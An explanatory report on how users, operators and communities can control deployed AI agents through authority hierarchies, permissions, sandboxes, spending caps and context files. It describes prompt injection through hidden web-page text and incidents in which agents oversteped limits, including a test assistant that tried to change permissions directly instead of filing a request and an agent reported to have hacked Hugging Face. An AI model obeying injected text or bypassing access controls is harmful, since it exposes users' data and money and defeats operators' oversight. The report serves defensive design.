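# How end users and communities can shape the behaviour of deployed AI agents

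## What changes when an AI system acts instead of answering

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, browsing or sending messages, over several steps toward a goal that a person set. Agents grew out of chatbots and may use the same language model, but they differ in the software around the model and in what the user has to do. A chatbot's user reads each reply and decides what to do about it, while an agent's user states a goal and may not look again until the work is over. By then the agent may have spent money, changed files or written to other people, some of whom never chose to deal with an agent.

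### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to a harness, the software that supplies its tools, loads its instructions and enforces permissions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October edition of the company's public document on how its models should behave, describes this process. The model receives a list of tools, with a note on what each one does and how to call it. It writes a message addressed to one of them. The tool runs, the harness adds the result to the conversation, and the model starts again from the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a message marked as the end of its turn.

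A model can only take into account what fits in its context window, the limited amount of text it can handle at one time. The instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier messages and the tool results all share that space. When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows the window, the software drops part of the history, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know which parts are still available to the model.

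Suppose a user asks an agent to move Friday's dinner for eight to next week, find somewhere with step-free access for under $40 a head, and let everyone know. The agent reads the calendar entry (step 1), searches the mailbox for messages about the dinner (2), reads them and finds seven names and one nut allergy (3), then looks for free evenings (4). It searches the web for restaurants (5) and opens five of their pages (6 to 10). It chooses one, checks the entrance on a map service (11) and opens the booking form (12). Wednesday at seven is full (13), so the agent books a table for half past seven (14), pays an $80 deposit with a saved card (15) and cancels Friday's reservation (16). It drafts a message to the guests (17), sends it (18), changes the calendar (19) and checks the new entry (20). It then tells the user that dinner is on Wednesday.

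Fifteen of those steps only read or draft. The other five change something outside the conversation, and some are much harder to undo than others. Moving a calendar entry back takes seconds. But the old restaurant may already have given Friday's table to someone else, the deposit may be gone for good, and seven people have seen the message. An early mistake can also spoil the result even if every later step goes perfectly, as it would if the agent overlooked the allergy at step 3.

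A chatbot given the same request would have produced a shortlist and perhaps a draft message, leaving the user to ring the restaurant, pay, and press send. A bad suggestion, such as a restaurant with three steps at the door, would have done no harm until the user acted on it. Nobody had to design that safeguard, because a chatbot could only make suggestions. An agent lacks it unless somebody deliberately builds in some version of it.

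### How much people can hand over, and how much they do

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as of May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot give reliable readings above that point. Few people would accept a 50% success rate for a job that involves their bank card. The time horizon also measures the size of the job, not how long an agent works between human messages, which is usually far shorter.

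People delegated more modest tasks in the first months of consumer agents. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack, Zyskowski and colleagues (2025) analysed the use of Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, between July and October 2025. Productivity and workflow tasks and learning and research tasks together made up 57% of requests to the agent. Two narrower categories, courses and shopping for goods, made up 22%. Of all requests, 55% were for personal purposes, 30% for professional ones and 16% for educational ones.

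Several of the researchers worked for Perplexity, and the data are the company's own. The users were early adopters of a newly released browser, so the mix of uses may differ among people who find an agent switched on in software they already had. The share of personal use still matters for control, because a person who sends an agent shopping at home is often the only one overseeing it, while an employee's agent usually has an administrator as well.

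### Who may give an agent instructions

Four kinds of people have a stake in what an agent does. The developer trains the model and sets its default behaviour. The operator is the business or administrator that deploys the agent and configures it for its users. The user gives it the task. Beyond them are people whom the agent affects whether or not they use it, among them communities with shared rules, such as open-source projects, and the owners of the websites it visits. (OpenAI's documents use "developer" for a customer who builds on its models, which here means the operator.)

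These people will sometimes want different things, and developers train their models to rank them. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, operators direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The commentator thezvi compared the editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged, so the fuller account in the 2025 edition remains a fair guide to how the ranking works.

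In that account, root rules rank first. Only the Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies under it can contain them, and no message can override them. Most are prohibitions, and when two conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. System rules rank second. OpenAI sets these too, and they can vary with the product or the user's age. The operator's instructions rank third, and the user's rank fourth. If an employer has configured the dinner agent never to pay deposits above $50, the user's consent at step 15 does not authorize a larger one.

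Much of the rest of the Spec consists of defaults, which apply until someone changes them. Only an explicit instruction can change a user-level default, but context alone can override the weaker kind, called a guideline. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has lifted the guideline against swearing without mentioning it. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the two kinds are separate because tone and style can drift with the conversation, but a change in something like truthfulness or objectivity should come from a request that people can see.

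In an important change for agents, the October 2026 revision lets users explicitly waive the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. The principle used to stand at root level but is now a user-level default. thezvi regrets the demotion but relays an assessment from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that little changes in practice given what users could already do. A loosely worded request should still not count as a waiver of everything. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new edition in which a user tells the agent to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means. The agent learns that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. It may not invent a death in the family, and must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. In another example, the agent plans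 a business trip to London with a $4,000 cap and a 24-hour deadline, and may not exceed either limit even if doing so would serve the user.

When two instructions have equal rank, the model follows the later one, even if the earlier one was a precaution. The new edition gives the example of a user who has asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate cake. The model should check once, then order the cake if the user confirms. thezvi objects that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, so that an earlier rule at least creates real friction when they later want to break it. OpenAI's choice lets the user's current wish override their earlier one, which seems right for most purposes. But people give agents rules in advance because they don't trust themselves to decide well in a hurry later, and under this ordering such a rule holds only until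 the user insists.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to trust Anthropic most, then operators, then users, roughly in that order. It compares the operator to an employer whose reasonable instructions a new member of staff would follow without demanding reasons. The order is not strict. An operator may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against them. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. thezvi describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as an appeal to character and virtue, and thinks the latest revision has, if anything, widened the contrast.

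In 2025, OpenAI relied partly on competition to protect users from operators. It gave operators broad latitude, trusting that those who restricted people too tightly would do badly in an open market. It also promised that no customisation in its own consumer products would override anything above guideline level, and encouraged operators to do the same without requiring it. Competition may well protect a shopper who can switch to another app, but it does little for an employee whose company chose the agent or a bank customer who has to go through one to reach their account. These users may not even know that an operator outranks them, since, as OpenAI notes, users may be unaware that the operator has given any instructions.

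### Text from strangers

An agent reads a lot of text that none of these parties wrote. Suppose one of the five restaurant pages contains a line, in white letters on a white background, telling booking assistants to first send the full guest list to a certain address. This is a prompt injection, text placed in material an agent reads to try to make it follow a stranger's instructions. A person would never see the line, or would find it absurd. The model receives it as text in the same context window as the user's request, and has to work out from labels and position who wrote it. A chatbot that follows the injected instruction gives a strange answer, which the user can ignore, but the dinner agent has access to the mailbox and could send the guest list.

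OpenAI assigns such text to the lowest level of authority. In the 2025 edition, this level is called "No Authority" and covers tool results, quoted passages and images. The model should ignore instructions in them unless someone with authority has delegated some of it. A user who writes "follow the steps in the attached checklist" delegates authority to the checklist. Otherwise, the text should have no authority, whether it gives orders or makes a moral appeal. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should likewise treat instructions inside documents and search results as information to consider, not as commands.

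This rule is needed because anyone can publish a web page or send an email. If an agent gave authority to whatever it read, any stranger who wrote to the user would have the user's own powers, including use of the saved card. The revised Spec gives this danger more prominence. According to thezvi, its list of risks now includes third-party manipulation as a separate category, whereas the older edition mentioned malicious instructions on websites as one way a model might come to pursue the wrong goal.

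A text with no authority over the model can still give it useful information, as a case in the new edition shows. A user asks for a chicken pad thai from anywhere nearby. While looking through the available context, the model finds an old order confirmation email in which the user had told another restaurant about a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to mention what it found and ask whether to add a note to the order, which leaves the decision with the user. Placing the order without comment counts as a failure. So does adding the note without asking, because that shares a private fact without the user's permission.

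The same rule also applies to people who mean no harm. A website owner who posts a reasonable request to visiting agents, or a volunteer project that asks them not to submit code, counts as a stranger too, and neither can command the agent. They have to persuade someone with authority over it (a user, operator or developer) or keep it out by technical means. The October 2026 revision gives them a little influence, since it adds a default of following relevant social norms and a request that models attend to the people their work affects. But a user or operator can presumably still override that default, and a model can follow a norm only if it can recognise it as one.

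All of this describes what developers intend. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. The article also mentions OpenAI's disclosure that an autonomous agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. The new Spec includes a root-level rule relevant to such cases: a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise.

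In March 2026 OpenAI gave several reasons why its models' behaviour can differ from what the document says. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach the wrong thing. It can never cover every situation, and a model may behave well in training for reasons that do not carry over to new situations. OpenAI released a set of test scenarios with this account. It interprets its results as broad improvement over time, and attributes a small part of the gain to judging older models by newer policies. Models therefore tend to follow the order of authority, but users cannot be certain that they will. By contrast, a model whose harness has no payment tool cannot make payments, whatever it has read.

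### When people can exert influence

With a chatbot, users exert influence by wording the question well and judging the answer. An agent can be influenced at four points, and different people have the means to do so at each.

| Moment | With a chatbot | With an agent | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a run | The user words the question and may save a few preferences | The user or operator decides which accounts, files and tools the agent can reach, sets budgets, and writes standing instructions that the harness loads | Operator, user |
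| During a run | The user reads the reply as it appears; there is little to interrupt | The user approves a plan or single actions, watches, redirects or interrupts | User, sometimes the operator |
| After a run | The user ignores a bad reply or asks again | The user or operator stops whatever is still running and reverses what can be reversed; other people may have to clean up too | User, operator, affected third parties |
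| Across runs | The user rates replies and complains to the developer | People revise standing instructions, communities and website owners publish and enforce rules for agents, and the public comments on the developer's defaults | Everyone, with very unequal weight |

The row for what happens during a run has changed the most. A chatbot's reply was over in seconds and did nothing by itself, so the user lost nothing by waiting for it to finish. The dinner agent has only one good time to ask about the restaurant, between steps 11 and 14. After that, the user can't correct the choice without losing something. Communities are almost absent from the first two rows. They usually encounter the agent only after it or its work has reached them, unless a user or operator brings the community's rules into the run.

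How much a user can influence an agent's run depends partly on the agent's design. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At the first level, the user is an operator, which here means the person at the controls rather than a business that deploys agents. The user directs the work and the agent helps on request. At the second, the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any point. At the third, the user is a consultant, and the agent leads but asks the user for preferences or expertise. At the fourth, the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs consent for something risky. At the fifth, the user is an observer, who can only monitor the run and use an emergency switch.

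In the dinner example, an operator would have asked for a list of restaurants, picked one, and then asked for a draft message. The agent would have asked a consultant a question after step 11, perhaps whether Wednesday or a shorter journey mattered more. It would have asked an approver for permission at step 15, before the deposit, and shown an observer a log.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. A company can take a very capable model and still build an agent that asks before it pays. If they are right, better models do not by themselves reduce users' influence over agents, although commercial pressure for convenience might. In practice, one agent can operate at several levels in a single run, opening web pages without asking but stopping for approval at the payment form. The levels also describe the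 role the designer intended for the user, which may differ from the user's actual role, as when someone asked to approve each request does so without reading it and becomes an observer.

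## Setting limits on what an agent can reach and do

A user who doesn't want the dinner agent to pay a deposit can write "don't pay any deposits" in the request, or can leave their card unconnected. The model may lose track of the instruction or ignore it, but without a card the payment fails. Users and operators can set other limits like this, which software outside the model enforces.

### Accounts, sandboxes, rules, caps and credentials

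Connecting an account usually gives an agent far more access than a single task needs. The dinner agent, for example, needs only seven names but gets years of correspondence. *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Bell, 2026) explains how to give Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in September 2026, its own email address, so that the user can share particular messages with it instead of the whole inbox. The reviewer in Engadget's *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* chose which other accounts to connect by considering the worst that could happen. She connected Spotify and the booking service OpenTable because a bad playlist or a table at the wrong restaurant would do little damage.

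Access can also be partial. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta says that users can let Muse read but not write, and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time.

A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment in which an agent can run programs and change files without touching anything outside. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT Agent works on a virtual computer whose terminal has limited network access. Each Muse agent has its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, and PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports the company's claim that no other person's agent can reach it. But a sandbox does little to limit what an agent does through connected accounts, so an email sent from inside one still reaches its recipient.

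Allow rules let a class of actions go ahead without a permission prompt, and deny rules block a class outright. In Meta's Muse, a separate program called Sentinel decides whether to allow a proposed action, block it or ask the user. Meta says nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. This still relies on software to recognise which actions are sensitive, so Engadget's reviewer suggested changing the default setting, "ask for some actions", to "always ask".

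A spending cap limits the total loss without requiring any judgment about what is worth buying. The newsletter There's An AI For That mentions a default cap of $100 a month in a protocol from Stripe, a payments company, and Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, that lets agents open accounts, register domains and put code online. Under such a cap, the dinner agent could still lose one $80 deposit, but not four. Some agents already handle larger sums. Meta puts the average order through Muse at more than $200, according to Inc. Russia, which also reports a claim by the founder of Instinct, a start-up with its own personal agent, that almost 40% of its users link a credit card within three weeks. Both companies have an interest in showing that customers trust them.

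A spending control has to cover every way of paying. Annica Benning, an Instinct user who appears in Mint's *Personal AI agents are great*, gets a link to approve each card purchase. The agent sent her one for a bikini, and she never approved it, but the order went through anyway. By her account, this happened because she had store credit with the shop, and the approval step applied only to cards.

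Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a service that a program may use an account. A credential with an expiry date stops working even if nobody revokes it. According to TechRadar's *I tried Meta's new Muse AI agent*, Meta says it stores users' logins separately and inserts them into the browser without showing them to the agent. This should stop a malicious web page from tricking the agent into revealing a password, but the agent can still do something foolish once it is logged in.

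### Why the connected system should enforce the limit

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala describes a test of an assistant that could file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly, though nobody had attacked it or told it to do so. A line in the prompt forbidding direct changes might have prevented this, but whether the agent followed it would have depended on the other things it was told, such as the deadline.

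If such an agent is working through an administrator's account, the change succeeds. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a trusted program to use its privileges for the wrong party. If the application can tell the agent apart from an administrator, it rejects the change, whether the cause was a persuasive user, a hidden instruction in a document or the model's own reasoning. Whoever set the limit didn't have to foresee any of these causes.

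Limits in the harness and in the connected system both hold whatever text the model produces, but a harness limit covers only actions that pass through the harness. A limit in the connected system can cover every request for that system's data, including requests that arrive by a route the harness's designers overlooked. If the agent logs in exactly as its user does, though, the system can't restrict the agent without also restricting the user.

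Limits that exist only as instructions can fail in ordinary use. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, gave Meta's AI agent, Muse, a minimum price for an item he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. The agent apparently suggested to a buyer that he would take $100 less, an error that Meta acknowledged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). A listing that automatically rejected lower offers would have enforced the minimum.

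Permissions are a crude way to limit an agent. Mint reports that Shane Mac, a start-up's chief executive, gave an agent called Grok Bot read-only access to his bank accounts. The agent couldn't move money, but it posted his balances to his company's Slack after mixing up chat groups with similar names. Mac had set up separate agents for personal and work matters and thought this kept the two apart. Read-only access protects the money, but keeping the balances private also requires a limit on where the agent can write.

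### One narrow grant, step by step

Vuppala gives an example of a better arrangement, in which a hypothetical employee, Emily, asks her company's assistant to get her viewing access to a dashboard about a customer, Acme.

1. Emily signs in, which establishes who she is. A trusted link matches her to her account in the analytics application.
2. The agent looks for the dashboard in a catalogue that shows only what she may discover, and asks her to choose if two match. From here on the workflow uses system identifiers, because display names can change.
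3. A policy check confirms that she works on the Acme account and may request viewing access.
4. The agent shows her exactly what it will submit, and she confirms. For a riskier request she would have to supply something the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a passkey. Otherwise the agent might press its own approve button.
5. The workflow records the agent, Emily's account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access. This authority expires if the agent doesn't use it.
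6. The request system compares the submission with the record and accepts it once. If the connection drops and the agent tries again, it gets the same tracking number instead of creating a second request.
7. A person with authority over the dashboard approves. A separate service, whose credential the agent never sees, checks that Emily is still eligible and makes the change.
8. The agent checks whether Emily's own account can now open the dashboard, since a missing licence could still block her.

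Two existing standards supply parts of this. Both are part of OAuth, the system behind the screens where users approve an app's access to an account. With OAuth Token Exchange, the agent can present one token that represents Emily and another that represents itself, and receive a token that identifies both. The application can then distinguish the agent's calls on her behalf from her own. Rich Authorization Requests let a program request permission for one action on one resource instead of broad access. Emily's employer still has to decide what she may delegate, and the application has to enforce that decision.

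Suppose Emily now adds that the owner is out and asks the agent to just give her access. With a shared administrator account, the agent could do so immediately, and could give anyone access to any dashboard. The log would show a routine change by a service account, without recording who requested it or whether anyone approved it. Under the narrow grant, the application rejects the call, and a log that the agent cannot edit links the rejected call to Emily's original request.

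The narrow version takes more work to build, and Emily waits longer. It is also one practitioner's proposal, without any measurements of how it performs at scale. But the worst the agent can do with its permissions is file one unnecessary request, even if the model misinterprets everything Emily says.

### When operator and user want different things

Emily sets few of these limits herself. Her employer, as the operator, decides which systems the assistant connects to, what each role may request and who approves. The AI Agent Index describes a commercial example, HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents from templates. Breeze requires approval for an agent's actions by default, but whoever builds the agent can change this. Agents that start automatically, such as when a record changes, can still run in the background without approval. Tool permissions and user roles further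 restrict what agents can do, and their reach outside the company is limited because they work mainly on its own databases and tools.

An employee can usually narrow what such an agent does for her but cannot widen it. Emily can refuse to confirm a request or keep a file out of the conversation. If she wants more than her employer allows, the result depends on where the employer put the limit. If the application enforces it, the call fails and she has to persuade a person rather than the agent. In Vuppala's design, the agent tells her that the request is waiting and offers a backup approver if company policy names one. If the limit exists only in the operator's instructions, the model must resolve the conflict. OpenAI and Anthropic both intend their models to put the operator first, but a model may not always do so.

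An employee who wants tighter limits than her employer has chosen is in a weaker position. She might want to review every email before the agent sends it, even though her employer has turned approval off. She can ask the agent to check with her first, but unless the product gives her a setting of her own, her request is only text in the prompt, and nothing forces the agent to follow it.

### What products document

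Buyers cannot easily find out which controls a product has. Staufer and colleagues' AI Agent Index covers 30 prominent general-purpose agents, chosen from 95 candidates, that were publicly available by 31 December 2025. Thirteen were enterprise platforms, twelve were chat products and five worked mainly through a browser or a device's screen. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from documentation, websites, demos and papers, and a second annotator reviewed every entry. They gave the companies four weeks to send corrections, and four of them sent substantive comments.

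| What the Index found in public documentation | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No way to stop it, although it runs autonomously | 4 |
| No means for the user to get involved during a run | 5 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches the rate limit | 12 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| No guardrails of any kind | 9 |

The researchers did not test the agents' behaviour, so these counts show only what companies disclose. The four agents without a documented stop (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) may still have one, and a documented stop may work badly. The gaps still matter because an operator can hardly rely on a control that the manual doesn't mention. Operators are also left to set many of the limits themselves, since seven of the 13 enterprise platforms describe guardrails that the customer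 can set up but no sandboxing or containment. Muse came out after the cut-off date, so the counts exclude it.

### How people misread a grant

Robb had another problem with Muse after he let it deal with buyers for a keyboard he had listed for CA$15 in late September 2026. The agent accepted an offer, sent the buyer Robb's home address and arranged an evening pickup. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the rest from Robb's screenshots. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied, "Yep I'm here!", though he was not available and did not know about the visit. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave him a negative rating.

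Robb first protested that he had approved none of this, but he found the explanation when he went through the records with Meta's staff. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* gives the clearest account of it. During set-up, Muse had offered him a choice between one-time and permanent permission to message buyers, and he had picked "Allow Always". The messages followed a template that contained the pickup address he had typed in himself. He had expected the agent to ask him again before accepting a particular offer. Meta said its review found no breach of the privacy settings. According to Robb, Meta also promised to explain the scope of the permission more clearly.

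Both readings of that button make sense. The setting covered a kind of action, sending messages, while Robb was thinking about results, such as a sale or a stranger at his door. On Facebook Marketplace, a seller can accept an offer in one message and give out an address in another, so permission to send messages was in effect permission to sell. A better permission would have let Muse answer questions about the keyboard but held back any message that agreed a price or contained the address.

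Robb told the agent to check with him before agreeing to any pickup, and it replied that it would. This limit depended on the agent following instructions, and it had also mishandled his minimum price. He later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, which limited its access whether or not it followed instructions.

People can just as easily underestimate what read access allows an agent to do. Captain Compliance reports that Anita Kirkovska, an Instinct user, became worried when the agent took a sign-up code from her email to finish a restaurant booking on Resy. Services send such codes to check that the person signing up controls the inbox. An agent with access to the inbox can pass that check, so connecting an email account may open other accounts the user never meant to connect. Here the agent used the code for the task she had set, but a prompt injection could make an agent with the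 same access fetch a code for a stranger. Giving the agent a separate email address avoids this, provided the user's important accounts send their codes somewhere else.

### Checking what an agent can reach

Users can start with the agent's own settings. Muse, Meta's AI agent, has a "connectors" tab that lists the services it can use and a "permissions" tab that controls how often it has to ask. But the connectors list may not show everything the agent can read. A Meta employee got a reminder from Muse to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she had never connected to it. A colleague then found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* carries the Reuters investigation, in which reporters replicated this access with help from staff at Signal and the AI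 Now Institute, a research group. Meta called the examples it was shown isolated incidents and said that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. The tests support the employees' account that Muse had this access, whatever users may have agreed to during set-up.

A check of what an agent can reach has to include the privacy settings of the phone or computer, especially those for notifications and, on a Mac, "Full Disk Access". Apple said in October 2026 that it would add new controls to the Mac because agents were reaching mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding this. Many online services also list the outside apps that can use an account, and an employee can ask the administrator for the equivalent list for a work account.

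Users can test a limit by asking the agent to do something harmless just beyond it, then checking the connected system. A user who has given the dinner agent read-only access to a calendar can ask it to add a test entry, then open the calendar to see whether the entry is there. This is a better test than asking the agent what it can do, because a model may describe its permissions wrongly, or decline a request and later carry it out when someone words it differently.

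Vuppala suggests a fuller test for operators that runs Emily's request three times. In the first run, the approval goes through, and her account should be able to open the dashboard. In the second, the agent tries to grant the access directly, and the application should refuse and leave her permissions unchanged. In the third, the connection fails just after the system saves the request, and a retry should leave exactly one request on file. The tester has to check the results from Emily's account, because a service account shows only what that account can see.

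Disconnecting an agent from an account may not delete the data it has already collected. Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company, disconnected Instinct from her Google account, and three hours later it summarised some of her emails. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, the connection was off, but Instinct had kept copies for later searches. Similarly, turning off memory sharing between ChatGPT and OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, does not automatically delete what the agent has already received. A user who disconnects an account should therefore also ask the company to delete what the agent has stored. Asking the agent about an old email afterwards may reveal a leftover copy, though a blank answer doesn't prove that the copy is gone.

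## Writing standing instructions the agent will follow

A spending cap can stop the dinner agent from paying a large deposit, but no permission setting will make it choose a quiet restaurant or write to the guests in Italian. Users have to state these preferences in words. Repeating them for every task is tedious, so many harnesses load standing instructions into the context window at the start of each run. Programmers have developed this practice the most, and the research on whether agents follow such instructions is almost all about code.

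### Where context files sit and what they contain

Programmers usually keep standing instructions in a context file, a plain text file in the project's repository (the folder that holds its code and change history). In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding harnesses and found that the harnesses rely on fixed search methods, including automatic discovery of context files. A file with the wrong name may therefore never reach the model.

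The instruction file's name differs between products. Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md, GitHub Copilot looks for copilot-instructions.md, and many tools share an open format called AGENTS.md. Claude Code began to support AGENTS.md on 18 September 2026. Before that, a project had to import it through a line in CLAUDE.md. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) describes how Claude Code combines several files. When a session starts, it reads the CLAUDE.md in the top folder and anything that file imports. It reads a CLAUDE.md in a subfolder only when the work touches that folder. If two loaded files conflict, the model has to resolve the conflict.

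*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) reports a census of 22,854 popular, recently active repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. In October 2026, 26.3% of them had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the top folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. Of the 2,388 projects with both files, 1,540 used CLAUDE.md only to point to AGENTS.md. Another 598 kept separate content in each, so a rule can go out of date in two places.

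The median project's instructions run to 818 words. About half of the statements are rules, and the rest describe the project or point to commands and documents. Rules on code conventions appear in 74.4% of the projects with instructions, rules on building the software in 72.6%, and rules on how the agent should work in 67.3%. One of the most common specific rules, to verify work before declaring it done, appears in only half of these projects. Some files contain rules meant for outsiders' agents. Projects give no reason for 74% of their directives. The shares by subject are rough, because language models sorted the statements and matched Zarzycki's own reading of a statement's broad subject only 43 to 50% of the time.

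The project's members may not have written all of this. In 15.8% of projects, the text has the signature of a command that drafts such files automatically, and in 1.6% a programming tool has inserted its own block. Someone who takes over a project should read the file before running an agent on it.

### How often agents follow the rules

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared 621 versions of context files with 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex later made in 268 repositories. From 14,902 candidate instructions they kept 6,552 that were explicit, called for a concrete action and would leave a trace in the files if followed. "Run the linter" fails the last condition, because a tidy file does not show whether the agent ran the linter, a program that checks for style errors. A language model then wrote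 a small checking program for each instruction. After validation, 2,053 instructions had both a working check and at least one commit to apply it to.

On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to, but few instructions had a compliance rate close to that average. Agents followed 54.4% of instructions every time and 8.3% some of the time, and they never followed the other 37.3%.

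Suppose a project has ten rules that apply to every commit. In the first case, the agent follows each rule 60% of the time, independently of the others. A typical commit then follows six rules, but which six varies, and only about six commits in a thousand follow all ten. Asking the agent to try again will often help, because it will probably follow a rule that it broke on the previous attempt. After five commits, a careful reviewer will have seen about nine of the ten rules broken at least once.

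Now suppose that the agent always follows six of the rules and never follows the other four. The average is still 60%, but no commit ever satisfies all ten rules, and retrying doesn't help. A reviewer who picks three rules at random and checks only those has a one-in-six chance of picking three that the agent always follows, and would then never see a violation. But checking a single commit against all ten rules exposes all four failures. The project can then rewrite those rules, enforce them some other way, or drop them. The real results are much closer to this second case.

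The split between instructions that agents always follow and those they never follow may look sharper than it is. The median instruction was judged on only three commits, and an instruction with one commit can only score 0% or 100%. Small samples cannot explain the whole split, though. If agents followed every instruction 60% of the time, chance would put at most 28% of those with three or more commits at 0% or 100%, but Voria and colleagues found 87.3% there. Faulty checks are a bigger worry. The researchers inspected 94 of the checking programs and judged that only 67 tested the instruction correctly. The most common fault was treating an example from the context file as a literal requirement, which can make a program fail commit after commit however well the agent behaves. Other programs passed commits that gave them nothing to check. The study also does not show how often an agent would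 have done the right thing without the instruction.

Compliance differed by kind of instruction:

| Kind of instruction | Instructions checked | Mean compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running the software | 62 | 69.9% |
| Implementation details, such as naming | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process, such as commit formats | 50 | 34.0% |

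When the researchers left out instructions with few commits, only the gap between implementation details and testing remained. The low figure for development process is plausible but is based on 50 instructions. Copilot's commits complied more often (66.0%) than Claude Code's (52.2%) or Codex's (51.2%), and the gap between Copilot and Claude Code remained under the stricter test. But projects that use different agents also write different rules, so a team should not choose an agent based on these numbers. A team that switches agents should recheck its rules.

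### Layout matters less than the length of the job

Guides for programmers recommend short context files with the important rules in prominent places. McMillan tested this advice in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The context file contained one trivial rule, to begin every new or changed function (a self-contained block of code) with the comment "@tracked". The comment never appeared in 1,669 functions from sessions without a context file, so any appearance in the other sessions could be credited to the file.

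The layout made no detectable difference. Compliance was 60.0% with a 25-line file and 64.0% with a 500-line file. It was 67.7% with the rule at the top and 61.8% with the rule at the bottom. That gap could be chance, but the experiment could not rule out position effects of up to about six points. Compliance was about 64% even when a second file told the agent not to put such comments inside functions, the same as without that file.

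The task mattered far more. Agents marked 84.4% of functions when they built a simple button and 45.1% when they reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also fell as a session went on, with each further function lowering the odds by about 5.6%. At that rate, an 80% chance of compliance would fall to about 69% after ten more functions. The actual decline was less even, and much of it came in the first three or four functions. When agents built an analytics page, the share of functions they marked in one type of file fell from 98% early in the session to 14% late in it. Another task showed no steady decline. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. In long runs, the harness may also lose a rule during compaction, when it replaces the working history with a summary.

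These sessions suggest another reason why so many rules in the field study scored zero. Voria and colleagues gave each commit a single verdict, and a check on a naming rule, for example, would require every new name to comply. An agent that gets 15 names right and one wrong would fail that check, as would an agent that ignores the rule. Agents may usually follow some of the rules scored as "never" followed, but seldom throughout a whole commit.

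### Rules that are out of date or in conflict

An agent may also follow a rule that is out of date. *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, a 2026 experiment, tested coding agents on context files with one outdated line. Agents used an old test command in 78 of 80 runs and followed an old procedure in 55 of 80. When the line gave the wrong location for some code, agents went there in none of 84 runs, because they had found the right file within two steps. With a corrected line, no run went wrong in any of the three cases.

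The user would have had trouble spotting the cause, because the agent mentioned the context file beforehand only twice in the 133 runs that took an outdated path. Deleting the line nearly solved the problem with the test command, leaving one bad run in 80. It worked less well for the procedure, where in 20 of 80 runs the agent guessed the outdated folder from the layout of the code. Deleting an old line is still better than leaving it in when the writer has no time to correct it.

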